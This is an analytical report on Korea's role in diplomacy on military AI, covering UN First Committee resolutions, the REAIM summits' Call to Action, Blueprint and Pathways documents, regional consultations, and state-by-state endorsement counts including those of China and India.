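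The 171 votes were cast in the committee and the 167 in the full Assembly, where the number of delegations present can differ, so the figures do not show that support grew by four states in a year. The website also calls the text the UN's "first and only" resolution of its kind, which is true only of resolutions on military AI as a whole. The Assembly has passed others on autonomous weapons, and in 2025 it adopted one on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The much closer nuclear vote suggests that the Korean-Dutch texts do so well because they call for discussion of a broad subject and leave the most disputed uses to other resolutions.

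By then, Korea's diplomats regularly led resolutions of this kind. The committee adopted a Korean-led resolution on young people and disarmament on the same day as the 2025 resolution on military AI, as Kayla Lee reported in *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*. In October 2026, Korea's UN ambassador became co-chair of a separate UN dialogue on AI governance, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Yoon's government promoted the work early on, and the foreign ministry has continued it under a president from a rival party.

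### From informal exchanges to a "structured dialogue"

Each year's resolution has added a little more discussion. The first asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views in a report. The second set up a three-day meeting in Geneva, where states could discuss the report, existing proposals for norms and possible next steps. The UN's disarmament office would then write a factual summary for the First Committee (UNODA).

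That meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was the first on military AI under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The agenda listed opening remarks by the Netherlands and Korea. Individual states or organisations had started earlier talks, including REAIM, outside the formal UN process (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Assembly had voted to mandate the UN meeting, which did not depend on a host's invitations.

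The third resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. In ordinary diplomatic language, this means organised talks with an agreed agenda, often over several meetings, whereas the June exchanges were a single event. It does not mean treaty negotiations. The phrase alone does not specify how often states will meet or whether they must agree on anything.

The provision seems to move towards an idea that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that trains diplomats and officers, had discussed three months earlier. Its *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) argued that the June exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent UN forum on military AI, though this would be difficult because so many separate initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. Korea and the Netherlands started or led several of those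 initiatives. If the dialogue becomes permanent, they will have to decide how much of the work should stay with REAIM.

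## What Korea's role changed in the agenda and in Asian participation

Korea probably had little effect on REAIM's agenda in 2023 and a moderate effect in 2024. The evidence that it brought in Asian states that would otherwise have stayed away is weaker and depends on a handful of countries.

### The 2023 programme

The three themes of the Hague programme were the technical characteristics of AI, its responsible military use, and governance. All three appear in the letter that Hoekstra and Ollongren sent to the Tweede Kamer on 8 July 2022, four months before the first dated record of Korea as co-host. According to the letter, participants would discuss the reliability, predictability and explainability of AI systems, and the advantages and weaknesses of using them in practice. They would also discuss which legal frameworks applied and how governments, companies and researchers could strengthen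 them.

Korea may still have had some early influence if it was among the 17 unnamed countries already in closer talks with the Dutch. But those talks concerned the conference's political results, so they are more likely to have affected the closing statement than the programme. The ministers had also consulted companies, academics, think tanks and non-governmental organisations about the content, so if Korea contributed at this stage, it was one of many contributors.

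### What the Blueprint added

Korea had much more control over the programme as host in 2024. Like the Hague summit, the Seoul summit had three plenary themes, and two of them, responsible use and governance, continued from The Hague. In the first, which was new, participants discussed how AI might affect international peace and security, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). This replaced the technical theme, which moved to two special sessions where experts explained AI to policymakers and discussed engineering.

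The Blueprint for Action, the document that REAIM (2024) issued at the end, has 20 paragraphs in three parts that match the plenary themes:

- Paragraphs 1 to 6 cover peace and security. They list risks such as an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, and single out five uses for "particular policy attention": weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.
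- Paragraphs 7 to 12 cover responsible use. Humans remain accountable and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. States should keep appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force, and develop legal reviews and confidence-building measures.
- Paragraphs 13 to 20 cover future governance, including help for developing countries, rules for data and more dialogue.

Most of this goes further than the Call to Action, which does not mention legal reviews or name the uses that need most attention. The Blueprint is weaker on data, though. In 2023 supporters agreed that states should establish adequate data protection and quality controls from the early design phase (REAIM), but a year later they agreed only that they needed to discuss such mechanisms further.

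The Dutch defence minister, Brekelmans, told Reuters that the summits were now "getting more towards action". In *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, the Reuters reporter Joyce Lee quotes Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) calling the document "an incremental step forward". Persi Paoli's description fits the text better, because the word "commit" introduces only three of its 20 paragraphs. Two of those are commitments to keep talking, and the third is a commitment to cooperate more on capacity-building, which means helping states gain the knowledge and skills to use and govern the technology.

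### Which additions came from Korea?

The public record does not show who proposed each paragraph of the Blueprint, and South Korea's foreign minister, Cho, called it a "joint achievement" in closing remarks posted on the foreign ministry's website. Any link to Korea must therefore be inferred from how closely the text matches what Korea wanted and said.

The paragraph on weapons of mass destruction calls for preventing AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire them, which fits well with the concern about North Korea that Park had raised in The Hague. Youn Jong Kwon, the Korean official who opened the first regional consultation for the summit, was the foreign ministry's director-general for nonproliferation and nuclear affairs. Because the ministry gave the subject to its nonproliferation staff, it probably wanted nonproliferation in the result, but several other governments, including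 the United States and Britain, probably did too.

Korea deserves less credit for the clause on nuclear weapons use, which appears in the same paragraph. It calls for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. A REAIM session in The Hague had already dealt with AI in nuclear command, and Britain, France and the United States had made the same promise in almost the same words in a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Korea probably brought existing wording into a much more widely supported document rather than writing the clause itself.

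Both provisions disappeared in 2026, when Spain was host. The Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) does not mention nuclear weapons or weapons of mass destruction. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Harjani and Liu did not find the nuclear omission surprising, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That explanation is incomplete, since the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had all endorsed the Blueprint with the nuclear clause in it. The change is consistent with Korea having pushed for the two provisions while it was host, but Spain may also have dropped them for reasons unrelated to Korea, such as hoping to keep the United States on board.

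Points 15 and 18 of the Call to Action already covered capacity-building. The Blueprint mainly made the language firmer, turning an invitation into a commitment, and capacity-building remained in the 2026 text.

Paragraph 6 matches Korean thinking more closely. It deals with keeping dangerous military AI from "irresponsible actors" and adds that such controls should not undermine "equitable access" to the benefits of AI outside the military. This seems to address Park's warning in The Hague that countries without the technology would have reservations about controls that held them back. In June 2024, the Korean government said it would incorporate the opinions it had gathered during the consultations (Publicnow, 2024), and developing countries may have asked for this provision there themselves. In that case, Korea would deserve credit for consulting them, but the idea would not be Korean.

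The last paragraph of the 2024 document describes responsible military AI as "a task of generations" that requires engagement with young people, whom neither the 2023 nor the 2026 document mentions. This small addition may be the most recognisably Korean one, since Korea leads a UN resolution on youth and disarmament and ran a youth programme alongside the Seoul summit.

### The regional consultations

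Korea's most direct effort to involve Asian governments was a meeting in Singapore on 26 and 27 February 2024, which it hosted with the Netherlands and Singapore. Foreign and defence officials came from 12 other states. Five were in Southeast Asia (Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam), and the rest were China, Japan, Mongolia, India, Pakistan, Australia and New Zealand. The three hosts organised it with RSIS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. Experts from the United Nations and think tanks also took part.

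The aims were to improve understanding of recent developments in military AI and to let governments discuss them openly before the Seoul summit. Youn told the officials that it was imperative to establish norms through a "balanced approach" to benefits and risks. This account comes from the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024), which does not report what the 12 states said in reply, so their views cannot be matched with particular paragraphs of the Blueprint.

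Singapore was the first of five rounds. The others were

- Türkiye on 22 and 23 May, for Southeast Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia,
- an online meeting on 30 May, for Europe and North America,
- Kenya on 5 and 6 June, for Africa,
- Santiago on 13 and 14 June, for Latin America and the Caribbean, with Chile and Costa Rica as additional co-hosts.

Asia went first, three months before the next region, but Korea was plainly trying to involve the whole world.

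Korea continued to consult governments in the region after handing over to Spain. On 20 and 21 May 2025 it hosted an Asia-Pacific consultation in Seoul with Spain and the Netherlands, which UNIDIR helped to organise. About 40 foreign and defence officials from 12 countries attended, according to *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025) by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry did not name the 12, so they may not be the same states as in Singapore. The officials were preparing for a summit in September 2025, but Spain then postponed it to February 2026, nine months after the consultation, by which time any momentum could have faded.

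### How the 12 states responded

If the Singapore meeting persuaded governments to take part, some of the 12 states would be expected to have endorsed later documents after not endorsing the one in 2023. The table compares the 12 states' support for all three documents.

| State | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
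| China | Yes | No | No |
| India | No | No | No |
| Indonesia | No | Not confirmed | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | Yes | Not confirmed | No |
| Mongolia | Yes | Not confirmed | No |
| New Zealand | No | Not confirmed | No |
| Pakistan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | No | Not confirmed | Yes |
| Thailand | No | Not confirmed | No |
| Vietnam | No | Not confirmed | No |

The 2023 column follows the official list of 57 names from the Government of the Netherlands (2023), dated 16 February 2023, the summit's closing day. The 2026 column follows the 45 names in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). That list is undated but probably later than 26 February 2026, when RSIS counted 40. "No" in these columns means the state is not on that year's list.

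The 2024 column is less complete. Korea's ministry announced 61 endorsing states on the closing day, 10 September, but its outcome statement does not name them. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that the ministry named Japan and Pakistan to the press, and The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) adds Australia. News coverage and analysts agree that China declined, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that India did too. "Not confirmed" means that these sources do not establish whether a state endorsed the Blueprint. New Zealand is a typical case. Its government wrote in a paper for the United Nations that it had "joined" a separate US-led declaration on military AI but had "engaged in" the REAIM summits. This wording suggests, but does not prove, that New Zealand did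 not endorse the Blueprint.

Five of the 12 states had already endorsed the 2023 document. Pakistan joined the endorsers in 2024, six months after the Singapore meeting, and the Philippines had joined by 2026. Over the same period, China, Malaysia and Mongolia dropped off the list. Endorsements within the group therefore fell from five to four, in line with the overall drop from 57 to 45.

Latin America offers a rough comparison. Of the 14 states at the Santiago meeting, Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador had endorsed the 2023 document. Only Chile and Ecuador are on the 2026 list. None of the other 11 joined, including Costa Rica, which co-hosted the meeting. The Asian group did slightly better, with two new supporters, but Latin America may have been harder to persuade. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) had already questioned how far states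 that want a complete ban on autonomous weapons, including Latin American ones, would take part.

Pakistan is the state most likely to have joined because of Korea's work. The timing fits, and Pakistan has stayed. But it has not publicly linked its decision to the consultation, and Singapore and the Netherlands also hosted that meeting.

### Why the totals differ

Signatory counts differ because reporters often round the totals and states can join after a summit closes. For 2023, Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) lists 60 signatories, while the official count is 57. For 2024, GZERO Media (2024) lists 60, while Korea counted 61. The 2026 figures vary more because support grew after the summit. A Reuters report in Dawn counted 35 on the closing day, RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish list has 45.

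Closing-day endorsements are the fairest comparison between summits. There were 57 in The Hague, 61 in Seoul and 35 in A Coruña. As a share of the governments attending, endorsements fell from about 70% to about two thirds and then to 41%. Seoul had four more endorsements than The Hague, but also more attending governments that declined to endorse.

### China and India

China sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministerial discussion, but it did not endorse the Blueprint and never publicly explained why. When reporters asked, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the delegation had set out China's principles, and pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping had launched in October 2023 (Fox News, 2024). The state-run Global Times (2024) accused foreign media of having "hyped" the decision. Ma Shengkun, who led the delegation, was a deputy director-general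 for arms control, while 38 participants in Seoul held ministerial rank.

Outside observers have offered several explanations for China's change of mind. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggests that China wanted to keep up with the United States in military AI, was wary of frameworks that might slow it down when American chip restrictions were already doing so, and preferred rules made at the UN to ones it saw as Western. The rivalry and the chip restrictions do not easily explain the change, because both already existed when China endorsed the Call to Action; the main American chip controls date from October 2022. China's own initiative is a better explanation, since it came between the two summits and gave China an alternative to promote.

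The nuclear clause, which GZERO Media highlighted, is another possible reason China did not endorse the Blueprint. But in November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could evidently accept the basic principle. It may still have disliked the Blueprint's version, which also covers actions that inform the decision, or have preferred to settle the matter directly with Washington.

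India has not endorsed any of the three documents, although its officials attended both the Singapore consultation and the Seoul summit. It has also declined to support UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, so its reluctance goes well beyond REAIM, and Korea was unlikely to overcome it with a two-day meeting.

### The limits of counting endorsements

A state's decision to endorse depends on the text as well as on who asked. The Call to Action was easy to support, but by 2026 the document included audit trails, incident reporting, testing for defined uses and a national official responsible for the subject. It was still voluntary, but a defence ministry would have had more to check before agreeing. Persi Paoli had warned in Seoul that going "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. Malaysia and Mongolia may have stopped endorsing for this reason, though neither is known to have explained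 its decision.

Relations between the major powers also changed, and Korea could do little about this. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the 2026 document. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports delegates saying that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Many Southeast Asian governments try to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, so the absence of both would have been a reason to wait.

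Attendance measures outreach more directly, and it gives Korea a better case. Governments from over 90 states came to Seoul, compared with 80 in The Hague and 85 in A Coruña. But the other defence meetings in Seoul that week probably raised attendance, and the count includes governments however small their delegations were; New Zealand's Defence Force, for example, sent one person, according to RNZ (2024).
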